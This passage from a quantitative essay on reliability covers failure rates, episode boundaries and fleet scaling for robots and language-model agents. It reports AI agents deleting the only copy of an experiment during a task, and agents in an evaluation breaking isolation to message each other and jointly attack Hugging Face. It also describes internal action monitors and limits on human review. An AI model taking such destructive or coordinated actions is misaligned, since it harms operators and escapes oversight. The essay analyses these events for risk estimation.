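These figures can be converted into one another if the hazard is constant, but if it changes, a single hazard rate no longer describes the robot and the other measures can conflict.

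The mean time to failure is the easiest measure to misread. A robot with a mean of 548 years will not last for centuries, because its parts will wear out long before then. The mean can also hide many early failures. If 10% of robots fail within 1,000 hours and the rest last 1.11 million hours, the mean is also about a million hours, but 10% fail during a three-year service life, compared with 0.55% at a constant hazard. For the gambler with favourable odds, the mean time to bankruptcy is infinite because some gamblers never go bankrupt. This is true even for a gambler who starts with a single unit and has a two-in-three chance of going bankrupt.

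Byl and Tedrake's slides list alternatives that include the most likely time to fall and the time at which the probability of having fallen passes a critical limit. The most likely time is useless under a constant hazard, because the most likely step is always the first. The critical time is more informative. The delivery robot reaches a 1% chance of catastrophe after about 10,000 hours, a hundredth of its mean time to failure, or five and a half years of use.

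The chance of failure over a service life is closest to what an owner wants to know, but it depends on the announced length of that life. Announcing 18 months instead of three years would halve the figure without making any robot safer. If owners then kept their robots for six years, the true chance of failure would be about four times the published figure.

Resets and maintenance create artificial episodes. A robot's weekly failure rate applies to every week only if each reset returns the robot to the same condition. A restart might clear an error in its memory but leave worn brakes and a wrong map. Resets do not reduce the risk if the hazard is constant. They help if problems build up between resets, and they can do harm if starting up is dangerous.

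### Where a language-model agent's episode ends

Developers of language-model agents can define an episode in several ways. In a test suite, an episode is normally one task started in a fresh environment, but in ordinary use the boundaries are less clear.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model that could work on its own for long periods. OpenAI observed new kinds of failure that its existing tests had not caught, and it paused access. According to the company, persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions, including kinds that tests for shorter tasks may miss. More opportunities would raise the failure probability per run even at a constant hazard per action, and the operator could correct for that by multiplying. Multiplying would not account for failures that develop only late in a run,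 because they never appear in short tests.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built new tests from these failures, gave users more visibility and control, and added monitoring of each run's whole sequence of actions. The change in monitoring suggests that single actions were too small a unit for judging at least some of the failures.

A boundary between episodes is a real one if nothing that affects the risk carries over it. The usual candidates can each fail this test:

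- **A conversation** ends when the user closes it or stops replying. The agent may have saved notes, changed files or sent emails, and these can affect later conversations.
- **A task** ends when the agent reports that it has finished. A program that it wrote or a job that it scheduled may keep running, so the harm can come after the end of the episode in which the agent caused it.
- **A context window** is the text that the model can take into account at once. When it fills up, the surrounding software may replace older text with a summary and let the agent continue. This is at best a partial reset, because a mistaken belief can survive in the summary while a safety instruction drops out of it.
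- **A persistent deployment** lasts from the moment an operator gives the agent access to its accounts and tools until someone withdraws it. Little of the agent's own state crosses this boundary, but the episode may last for months, and an operator may have only one of them to observe.

Even in an experiment, one episode can affect another, because resetting an agent's memory does not undo its changes to the environment. In the AISI test in July, this happened through messages that one agent left for others.

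The available records can also rule out some units. Anthropic's difficulty grouping API requests into sessions shows that a provider may be unable to count conversations or tasks, let alone persistent deployments. The operator running the agent can often see where these begin and end better than the company that supplies the model.

The choice greatly affects the reported risk. The earlier assumption was one catastrophe in 10,000 coding sessions, with 111 tool calls per session. A persistent agent that makes 111 calls an hour, day and night, does the equivalent of 8,760 sessions a year. If each call is as dangerous as one in an ordinary session, the agent has a 7% chance of causing a catastrophe in a month and a 58% chance in a year. To keep the yearly chance at 1%, the developer would have to reduce the rate to about one in 870,000 sessions.

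## Failure rates that change during a run

Multiplying an hourly failure rate by the length of a run gives the correct expected number of failures for every length only if the hazard is constant. The delivery robot's rate of 5 × 10^-7 catastrophes per half-hour trip becomes 5 × 10^-6 for five hours of driving without a reset if the fifth hour is as dangerous as the first.

A common model for hazards that change is the Weibull curve:

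P(no failure by time t) = exp(−(t/s)^k).

The scale s determines how long runs tend to last, and the shape k determines how the hazard changes. It falls during the run if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. A run m times as long accumulates m^k times the hazard. Here is the five-hour risk for three robots with the same rate per half-hour trip:

| Shape k | Hazard during the run | Chance of a catastrophe in five hours |
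|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Falls | 2.0 × 10^-6 |
| 1 | Constant | 5.0 × 10^-6 |
| 2 | Rises | 5.0 × 10^-5 |

An operator who counted only the trips that ended in catastrophe could not tell these robots apart, however many trips they made. The walking robots settled at a constant leak rate within a few steps, but an agent working through a long task may not.

### A half-life for agents

The best-known data on long tasks come from METR, a research non-profit. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve for each agent that predicts the chance of success from that time. Most of the tasks involve software. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

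Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent fails at a constant rate h per minute a human would need for the task. The chance of success on a task of length t is then exp(−ht), and the 50% horizon is a half-life, equal to ln 2/h. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. One possible reason for the constant rate is that a long task consists of many subtasks and the agent has to succeed at all of them.

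The model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the data.

### Human task time as a unit

In this model, exposure is the time a human would take to do the task, not the time the agent runs. Suppose an agent with a half-life of one human-hour spends ten minutes on a task that takes a human an hour. Its hazard is 0.69 per human-hour but 4.2 per hour of running. Running the agent faster would raise only the second figure, so human time is a good unit for comparing agents. However, an operator who has only a log of running hours cannot use it.

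Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR typically timed about four attempts at each task and used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks without valid timings. When they estimated how hard each task was for AI systems, difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A constant failure rate per human minute cannot be right in that range, because a half-life of 15 minutes, for example, would give a 91% chance of success at 2 minutes and 25% at 30.

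These failures are failed tasks, which may harm nobody, and an agent can do serious damage while completing its task. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, examined 2,518 agent runs and flagged 65 unsafe actions, of which 75% were irreversible. In one run that counted as solved, the agent freed disk space by deleting the only copy of a long-running experiment. Many of the unsafe actions came late in long runs, as the agent ran short of context or other resources. The hazard of harm could therefore rise during a run even if the hazard of task failure did not, but the audit doesn't report the rate per step needed to check this.

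### The Weibull correction

Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after Gus Hamilton had fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. The fitted shape parameter, k, was significantly below 1 for every model, which suggests that the hazard fell as tasks got longer. The value of k was about 0.6 for most agents and about 0.37 for humans, whose hazard appeared to fall faster.

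The table shows what this means for an agent with a 50% chance of success at one hour. It also includes the log-logistic curve that METR uses, 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon. Here β is 1, which makes the 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon.

| | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure at 6 minutes | 7% | 16% | 9% |
| Chance of success at 10 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 9% |
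| 80% horizon | 19 minutes | 9 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 36 seconds |
| 99.9% horizon | 5 seconds | 0.07 seconds | 4 seconds |

Under the Weibull curve, the hazard falls from 1.04 per human-hour at six minutes to 0.42 at one hour and 0.17 at ten hours. The agent fails more short tasks and fewer long ones than the constant-hazard model predicts. A human with the same one-hour horizon and a k of 0.37 would fail 26% of six-minute tasks and complete 20% of ten-hour ones.

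The correction also changes how much a lower hazard lengthens horizons. Dividing the hazard by some factor at all times multiplies every horizon by that factor if the hazard is constant, but not in general. In the web version of the 2025 article, *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, Ord mistakenly adds that this holds whatever the shape of the curve. With k = 0.6, halving the hazard at every moment multiplies every horizon by 2^(1/0.6), or 3.2, and a 34% reduction doubles them.

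The Weibull and log-logistic curves fit the data about equally well, though the log-logistic fits slightly better. But Ord reports that the 99% horizon is twenty times shorter under the Weibull fit, and concludes that horizons at this level are deeply uncertain.

Catastrophes should be far rarer than one in a hundred. For a failure probability of one in a million, the agent in the table would have to keep to tasks of 5 milliseconds under the constant hazard, or 0.7 microseconds under the Weibull curve, and no tasks are that short. The fitted curves summarise performance where agents fail often, so they cannot support an estimate of failures this rare.

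### Easy and hard tasks

A falling hazard across a set of tasks does not require any agent to become more reliable during a run. Suppose half the tasks have a constant hazard of 1 per hour and the other half a constant hazard of 0.01. The average hazard at the start is 0.505 per hour. After five hours, 95% of the runs on easy tasks have survived, but only 0.7% of those on hard tasks, so the average hazard among the survivors is

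(0.0067 × 1 + 0.951 × 0.01)/(0.0067 + 0.951) = 0.017 per hour.

The average failure rate has fallen thirtyfold because the hard tasks have dropped out. Applying the rate of 0.017 per hour to a new batch of the same tasks would predict that 8% of them fail within five hours, but 52% would. An agent that had survived five hours on a hard task would still face a hazard of 1 per hour.

Ord pointed out this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 article. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curves cannot rule it out. If tasks can differ in difficulty by any amount, a fitted Weibull k of 0.6 is consistent with any within-task k of 0.6 or more, including values above 1. In one simulation, every task had a constant hazard, but the fitted k was 0.53, lower than the value for most real agents.

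### What repeated runs add

Running the same agent on the same task several times provides some of the missing information. Suppose a task has difficulty Z, and a run succeeds with probability exp(−Z(t/s)^k). Two independent runs then both succeed with probability

exp(−2Z(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k) × t/s)^k).

The right-hand side is the chance that one run succeeds on a task that is just as difficult (the same Z) but 2^(1/k) times as long. Zhao therefore estimates k from the distance between the curve for one success and the curve for two. If the 50% horizon for one run is an hour, the horizon for two successes is 30 minutes with a constant hazard, 19 minutes with k = 0.6 and 42 minutes with k = 2.

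On METR's data, this method gave no evidence that the hazard fell within tasks for any model. It suggested a rising hazard for the five most capable models in the older of two data releases. The evidence for a rise was weaker in the newer release. Three of the five models that allowed the best version of the test showed a rise, but none of ten did in a separate check that used only tasks on which humans had been timed.

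Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs of the same task, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. About 60% would be expected if the chance of success depended only on the agent and the task's length. The higher figure supports the view that tasks of equal length differ greatly in difficulty.

It also shows a weakness in reading k as a measure of how the failure rate changes during a run. If an agent always solved some tasks and never solved others, repeated runs of each task would all have the same result, and the method would give an infinite k even if the agent did not get worse with time. Zhao acknowledges that this reading depends on treating a long task as a short task continued, and that difficulty may grow faster than human time. The method also assumes that repeated runs are independent and that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length.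 The results therefore undermine the claim that agents become more reliable during a run, but they do not establish that agents become less reliable.

### The same task at different lengths

Experiments that lengthen one simple task avoid much of this problem. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a dictionary that listed a number for each word. On each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. They checked each addition against the model's previous total, so an earlier mistake did not count again. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but their accuracy per turn fell as the task went on.

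To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors in the history, the less accurate the models were on turn 100. Larger models handled length alone better, but past errors still reduced their accuracy. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this weakness, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The effect may therefore be smaller in recent agents, most of which reason this way, though adding numbers is much simpler than the work they do.

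Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, had models shift letters along the alphabet, add long numbers and multiply strings of symbols. In all 19 combinations of model and task, accuracy fell faster with length than a constant error rate per step would produce. But longer problems also had longer inputs from the start, so the error rate may have depended on the total length of the problem rather than on how far the model had got.

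Late steps can also be harder than early ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave a small model a 400-step bookkeeping task in which it had to process records, keep a count and flag any record it had already seen. The hazard for missed or mistaken duplicates rose from 0.0019 per step in the first half to 0.011 in the second, while the model never lost count in 8,000 steps. But duplicates that came 150 or 300 steps after the original could occur only late in the run. When the gap was 5 or 40 steps, the model missed 7 of 120 duplicates in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second, so there was no sign of a decline at constant difficulty.

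Part of the rise therefore came from a change in the mix of demands, the reverse of what happens when hard tasks drop out. False alarms also became more common, rising from 1 in 3,860 new records to 39 in 3,740. Serval could not separate the effects of time, length of text and number of stored records.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Real agents also make mistakes in clusters. In the software runs that Rahman and colleagues examined, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer-use tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

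Clustering on this scale need not make the error rate rise for long. If each step depended only on the one before, the share of wrong steps in the software runs would climb from 3.0% to 4.8% within a few steps and stay there. Some of the clustering may come from hard tasks, on which any step is more likely to be wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study that controlled for model and task and still found that after a tool call deviated from the usual path, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to deviate too.

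The same paper describes a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. As with the robot that can be steady, stumbling or fallen, the hazard starts at zero, then rises and levels off. For illustration, let a clean agent make an error with probability 1% per step, and let a contaminated one fail with probability 2%. The rest depends on the chance of recovery:

| Chance of recovery per step | Hazard after levelling off, per step | One failure in |
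|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0009 | about 1,100 steps |
| 2% | 0.0044 | about 230 steps |

Poor recovery also delays the levelling off, from roughly ten steps to roughly fifty.

How well an agent recovers from a mistake depends partly on its environment. Rahman and colleagues found that, after a first mistake, agents still solved 72% of software tasks but only 19% of computer-use tasks. They attribute the difference to feedback, since failing tests reveal errors the agent missed.

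Success rates on whole tasks give mixed evidence about how failure rates change during a run. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compares ten models on short tasks and on long tasks with about four times as many steps. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so a constant failure rate per step would give a success rate of 0.758^4, or 33%, on long ones. Its actual rate was 22.2%. Across all ten models, however, average success fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, which is better than the 34% that the same calculation gives for the average. On very long tasks, average success was 52.1%.

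The paper attributes shortfalls like Qwen3 30B's to agents persisting in their errors. That cannot be the whole explanation if a single error is enough to fail the task, because nothing after the first error changes the outcome. It could be right if errors take time to become failures, as in the model with a contaminated state. Alternatively, the longer tasks may have contained harder steps.

### Testing for the full length of a run

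An operator can avoid assuming a constant hazard by testing runs as long as those in actual use. To show with 95% confidence that a ten-hour run has at most a 1% chance of failing, the operator needs 300 independent ten-hour runs without a failure, or 3,000 hours, by the 3/n rule.

A constant hazard of 10^-3 per hour would also take 3,000 failure-free hours to demonstrate, so dropping the assumption of a constant hazard does not increase the total. But the operator could no longer replace the 300 ten-hour runs with 3,000 one-hour runs, because these would not test any hour after the first. To find out when the risk arises, the operator would need more hours of testing. Bounding the hazard at 10^-3 in each of the ten hours separately would take 3,000 failure-free ten-hour runs, or 30,000 hours, because each run passes through each hour only once.

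## How the number of copies multiplies a rate

The delivery robot's mean time to failure is a million operating hours, which takes one robot 548 years but the whole fleet of 2,000 only 100 days. For any set of copies (running instances of the same agent, physical or digital),

expected failures in a period = copies × operating hours per copy × failure rate per hour.

Each robot drives five hours a day, so the fleet drives 10,000 hours a day. At 10^-6 catastrophes per hour, that gives 0.01 a day, or 3.65 a year. The table shows the yearly figures for different fleet sizes. The last column assumes that robots fail independently, but the expected number does not depend on that assumption.

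| Robots | Operating hours a year | Expected catastrophes a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,825 | 0.0018 | 0.18% |
| 20 | 36,500 | 0.037 | 3.6% |
| 2,000 | 3.65 million | 3.65 | 97% |
| 20,000 | 36.5 million | 36.5 | over 99.99% |

A company that tries out 20 robots for a year will probably see no catastrophe. If it then buys 2,000 of the same robots, it will probably see at least one in the following year, even though each robot is no more dangerous. The trial was weak evidence of safety. It ran for 36,500 hours without a catastrophe, so the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 8.2 × 10^-5 catastrophes per hour, and at that rate the full fleet would cause 300 a year.

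Some operators count the agents running at any one time instead of the agents they own, which already accounts for idle periods. On average, about 417 robots (2,000 × 5/24) are running at once, and multiplying that number by 24 hours gives the same 10,000 hours a day. Multiplying all 2,000 robots by 24 hours would overstate the exposure almost fivefold.

### From a tolerable total to a rate per copy

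The formula also works in reverse:

highest acceptable rate per hour = tolerable failures in a period / (copies × operating hours per copy).

Suppose a city council will tolerate one catastrophe in ten years from all the delivery robots on its streets. Twenty robots drive 365,000 hours in that time, so each can have a catastrophe rate of at most 2.7 × 10^-6 per hour, and the example robot meets that limit. With 2,000 robots, the limit falls to 2.7 × 10^-8 per hour, and the same robot's rate is about 37 times too high.

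In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) set a target failure rate for self-driving cars using a hypothetical fleet of a million vehicles that each drive for an hour a day. They allow one catastrophic failure in the whole fleet every 1,000 days. The fleet drives 10^9 hours in that time, so the target is 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour. At that rate, the owner of one such car could expect to wait 2.7 million years for a catastrophic failure.

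*Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Concas, Nurminen and colleagues, 2020) repeats the example but uses "failure rate" for the fleet's figure, one failure in 1,000 days. A reader who took that as the rate for a single car driven an hour a day would overestimate the car's rate by a factor of a million.

They add that a statistically significant test would take several billion hours. The 3/n figure for this target is three billion hours, or 3,000 days of driving by all million cars. The fleet's size cancels out because a larger fleet needs a lower rate per car but also accumulates hours faster. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet fails at most once in some period, the entire fleet has to run for three such periods without a failure. For the council's ten-year target, that means 30 years. Driving alone therefore cannot show that a fleet meets such a target before the full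 fleet is on the streets.

A million cars driven an hour a day are also a small part of a country's traffic. According to RAND, Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, which is about 100 billion hours at 30 miles per hour. If every car had a rate of 10^-9 per hour, the country would have about 100 catastrophic failures a year. Keeping the total to one failure in 1,000 days would require a rate of about 3.7 × 10^-12 per hour. A target of 10^-9 per hour therefore means little to the public without the number of cars it will apply to.

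A small rate can produce a large total. In the United States in 2013, human driving led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or 32,719 deaths in all. Google's self-driving fleet had 55 vehicles when RAND wrote its report. At the same rate, 55 cars each driving 10,000 miles a year would be involved in one death about every 167 years.

### Where aviation's 10^-9 comes from

Koopman and Wagner's target equals the limit that aviation regulators set for catastrophic failures, but the regulators arrived at it without counting aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains the derivation in AMC 25.1309, its guidance on the systems of large aeroplanes:

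1. Historically, operational and airframe-related causes led to about one serious accident per million flight hours, a rate of 10^-6.
2. About 10% of these accidents came from failures in the aircraft's systems. A new design should do no worse, so all its systems together may cause at most 10^-7 serious accidents per hour.
3. Nobody can check that total until every system has been analysed. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share, 10^-9 per flight hour.

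EASA describes the figure of 100 conditions as arbitrary. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, their combined rate would equal the historical 10^-6.

The fleet enters through the definition of "extremely improbable", the term that regulators attach to the figure of 10^-9. Both EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration, in its Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B (2024), use it for failure conditions that they do not expect to occur in the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type. How well the words match the number depends on how many aeroplanes the manufacturer sells. Here are the expected occurrences if each aircraft flies 50,000 hours in its life:

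| Aircraft of the type | Total flight hours | One condition at 10^-9 | All 100 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 million | 0.01 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 100 million | 0.1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 500 million | 0.5 | 50 |

For a type with 200 aircraft, a condition at the limit has a 1% chance of ever occurring, which fits the definition well. For a type with 10,000 aircraft, the chance is 39%, and an event that likely is hard to call unexpected. The last column is a worst case because it assumes that an aircraft has 100 such conditions, all at the limit.

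Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues justify their target of 10^-9 deaths per hour of driving partly by comparing it with the probability that a wing detaches in mid-air. But a detached wing is a single failure condition, while their target covers all deaths. The corresponding aviation target for all systems together is 10^-7, a hundred times looser. Cars may still need the stricter target because there are so many of them.

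### Thirty thousand agents at once

An operator has to buy each additional robot but needs only computing power to start another copy of a software agent. Soni (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. That makes about 720,000 agent-hours a day.

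Suppose these agents had the delivery robot's catastrophe rate of 10^-6 per hour. This rate is invented and is not an estimate for any real agent. The expected total would be

30,000 × 24 × 10^-6 = 0.72 catastrophes a day,

or one every 33 hours. Limiting the total to one a year would take a rate of 3.8 × 10^-9 per agent-hour, not far from the limit for a single failure condition in an aircraft.

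Anthropic publishes real counts of a much milder kind of event than a catastrophe. A monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about 21,000 in total. If all these decisions came from the 30,000 agents, each agent made about 45 decisions an hour and had one block roughly every 1,000 hours, while the platform as a whole had one every two minutes. Some blocks may be false alarms, and the count leaves out any harmful action that the monitor let through.

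A second monitor examines transcripts afterwards. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) reports that it flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the most pressing cases reach a human. At five million agent-hours a week, that is about one flag per 50 agent-hours and one human review per 100,000 agent-hours. The number of flags should grow with the number of agents, but the number of human reviews may depend mainly on how much people have time to read. If the number of agents doubled and people still reviewed 50 cases a week, human reviews per agent-hour would halve even if the agents were no safer.

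What counts as an agent-hour also matters. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Anthropic has over 3,500 employees, according to Inc. Russia's coverage of the study. If 3,500 people work 40 hours a week, six times their hours is 840,000 agent-hours a week, equivalent to 5,000 agents running day and night. That is a sixth of the platform's count, presumably in part because many agents on the platform work without a person in the conversation.

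Inc. Russia also reports that agents spend 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a human to reply. If a waiting agent can do no harm, only a fifth of the session time counts as exposure. A rate of 10^-6 per active hour is then 2 × 10^-7 per session hour, and multiplying session hours by the active-hour rate would overestimate the number of failures by a factor of five.

### Growth at a fixed rate

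For software agents it helps to write out the speed as well:

expected failures per day = copies × hours per copy × actions per hour × failure rate per action.

If an operator doubles the number of copies, extends their day from 8 hours to 24 and runs them 2.5 times as fast, expected failures rise 15-fold at the same failure rate per action. Higher speed adds failures only if the agents use the time they save to do more work. If they finish the same work in fewer hours, the higher speed does not change the expected number of failures.

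Inc. Russia reports that agents' hours at Anthropic first exceeded employees' hours in March 2026, so the ratio took about five months to rise to six to one. If the failure rate per agent-hour stayed fixed, the expected number of failures per hour of human work would have risen about sixfold in that time.

Usage grew even faster when measured in money. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (2026) reports that the value of Anthropic's internal usage, at the prices customers pay, rose more than 250-fold between January and September, doubling about once a month. Value is a poor proxy for exposure, because a more expensive model or a longer answer raises it without any additional action. But if exposure grew even a tenth as much, the failure rate would have had to fall 25-fold to keep the expected number of failures constant.

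Outsiders cannot independently count the agents running inside a company. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several other organisations to monitor key metrics.

### The risk to one person and the total for society

A person's risk depends on the number of robots per resident as well as the rate per robot-hour. If the 2,000 robots work in a city of a million people, 3.65 catastrophes a year is an average risk of 3.65 × 10^-6 per resident per year. Sixty such cities with 2,000 robots each would together have 219 catastrophes a year, but the average risk to each resident would be the same.

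The UK Health and Safety Executive set limits for an individual's annual risk of death in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It regards a risk above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for a worker, and above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public on whom others impose it. It considers a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between these levels, whoever creates the risk must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable.

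Even if every robot catastrophe caused a death, the average resident's risk would fall in this middle band. But someone who lives beside the depot gate and meets 30 times as many robots as average would face a risk of 1.1 × 10^-4, just over the limit.

Traffic crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013, or roughly 1 in 9,700 of a population of about 316 million. HSE did not write its limit for ordinary driving, but the comparison shows that a risk close to that limit can mean tens of thousands of deaths a year when a whole country bears it.

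HSE also has a threshold for societal risk, meaning the risk of accidents that kill many people at once. It considers the risk from a single major industrial activity intolerable if accidents with 50 or more deaths would happen more often than once in 5,000 years. An activity at that limit, with exactly 50 deaths per accident, would cause an average of 0.01 deaths a year. The robots cause 365 times as many casualties, but the threshold does not apply to them because no single collision could kill 50 people. An operator could therefore satisfy both HSE criteria and still cause a large total number of casualties, which it has to calculate with the fleet formula.

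This threshold is a rate per site. If 100 industrial sites were each exactly at the limit, the country could expect an accident of this size every 50 years on average.

### Reactors, sites and the world's reactors

Nuclear regulators measure exposure in reactor-years, where one reactor-year is a year of operation by one reactor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses 10^-4 per reactor-year as a benchmark for damage to the reactor core. Here is what that means for more than one reactor:

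| Exposure in one calendar year | Reactor-years | Expected damaged cores | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reactor | 1 | 10^-4 | 10,000 years |
| A site with four reactors | 4 | 4 × 10^-4 | 2,500 years |
| The world, at roughly 400 reactors | 400 | 0.04 | 25 years |

Someone who lives near the site cares about the second row, because an accident at any of the four reactors could force them to evacuate. An energy ministry that relies on public confidence in nuclear power may care more about the third row.

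The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so the benchmark predicts two damaged cores. The three best-known accidents are Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, which give a rate of 1.5 × 10^-4 accidents per reactor-year. One tsunami caused three reactors to melt down at Fukushima, so these accidents damaged five cores, a rate of 2.5 × 10^-4 per reactor-year. When one event can disable several reactors, multiplying a rate per reactor by the number of reactors can give the right number of damaged cores and still overstate the number of separate accidents.

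## Copies that fail together and inputs that carry most of the risk

Dependence between copies changes the distribution of the number of failures, but not the expected number. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent each have a probability of 10^-3 of failing in a given year. The expected number of failures is one a year in every case below.

If 1,000 copies each have a 0.1% chance of failing in a year, and they fail independently, the chance of at least one failure that year is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%. If every failure instead comes from a cause that affects all the copies, such as a faulty software update, the chance of any failure that year is 0.1%, but all 1,000 copies fail when it happens.

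Failures of several copies with one shared cause are called common-cause failures. A simple way to include them is the beta-factor model, which divides each copy's failure probability p into two parts. A share β comes from causes that make every copy fail at once, and the rest comes from causes that affect each copy separately. For n copies,

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − βp) × (1 − (1 − β)p)^n.

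The table compares three values of β for the 1,000 copies. The standard deviation measures how far the yearly number of failures typically lies from its mean of one.

| Shared part of the risk (β) | Chance of any failure | Chance that all 1,000 fail | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 10^-3,000 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 59% | 10^-4 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 10^-3 | 32 |

A β of 0.1 is easy to overlook because it lowers the chance of at least one failure by only four percentage points, but it raises the chance of losing every copy from practically zero to one in 10,000. The model is crude, since a real shared cause may affect only some copies, such as the robots with one make of camera.

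Running more copies does little to reveal a fault they all share. Suppose 10% of the delivery robots' catastrophe rate comes from a software fault that would make all 2,000 robots cause a catastrophe at once. The fleet still averages 3.65 catastrophes a year. About 3.3 of these happen one at a time, and the rest come from an event that happens on average once in 5,500 years and causes 2,000 catastrophes. By the 3/n rule, 50 years without such an event would show only that its rate is below 0.06 a year, however large the fleet. At 0.06 events a year, the shared fault would cause an average of 120 catastrophes a year.

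### One failure or 700

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

The failure rate per agent was 58%. If the 1,200 agents had acted independently, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 56% to 61%. Treating the whole evaluation as the unit gives one failure in one trial, which rules out only failure probabilities below 5% at the same level of confidence. The first interval is far too narrow for predicting what another group of agents would do, because the 1,200 agents were not independent trials.

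For the company under attack, this was one incident. Someone studying how readily agents join an attack already under way would count all 700, while someone estimating how often such attacks begin would count one. A report should therefore give both numbers and list which agents could communicate. The beta-factor model describes this kind of dependence poorly because it doesn't represent one copy's failure causing another's.

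### Do learned systems share their errors?

Copies can also fail together without communicating, because they have the same weaknesses. Even separately trained networks share some weaknesses. In 2021, Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small image classifiers and measured the correlation between their errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 if both networks always fail on the same images. For handwritten letters, the correlation was about 0.71 when both networks were trained on the same images and 0.58 when they were trained on different ones. For small photographs, the figures were about 0.74 and 0.66. Changing the architecture or the starting weights made almost no difference.

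For two networks with the same error probability p and correlation ρ,

P(both fail) = ρp(1 − p) + p².

The networks trained on different letters were each wrong on about 10.4% of the images. Their errors had a correlation of 0.58, so both were wrong on about 6.5% of the images, six times the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent.

For small p, the formula is close to ρp + p², so ρ has nearly the same effect as β in the beta-factor model. Suppose two pedestrian detectors each miss one person in 10,000. If they were independent, both would miss the same person once in 100 million encounters. A correlation of 0.01 raises that to about one in a million, so the second detector reduces the risk by a factor of 100 instead of 10,000. Gottschalk and colleagues also calculate that proving that the correlation is low enough to rely on takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

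Those networks were simple, and a correlation among frequent errors may not hold for rare ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose at random among the three wrong options. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies.

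Random choice is a weak baseline for measuring shared errors because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrects for this by using other models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer is. The study tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. Its measure of shared errors is 0 at the level expected by chance and 1 at its maximum.

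Tieman and Markou wanted to find out which models fail more independently. They asked each model open-ended questions and tested how well a compression program could store two models' answers together, since text with similar patterns compresses better. The measure of shared errors fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar, so even these pairs shared more errors than chance would explain. Differences in the meaning of the answers were almost unrelated to shared errors. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether choosing dissimilar models makes a combined system more reliable.

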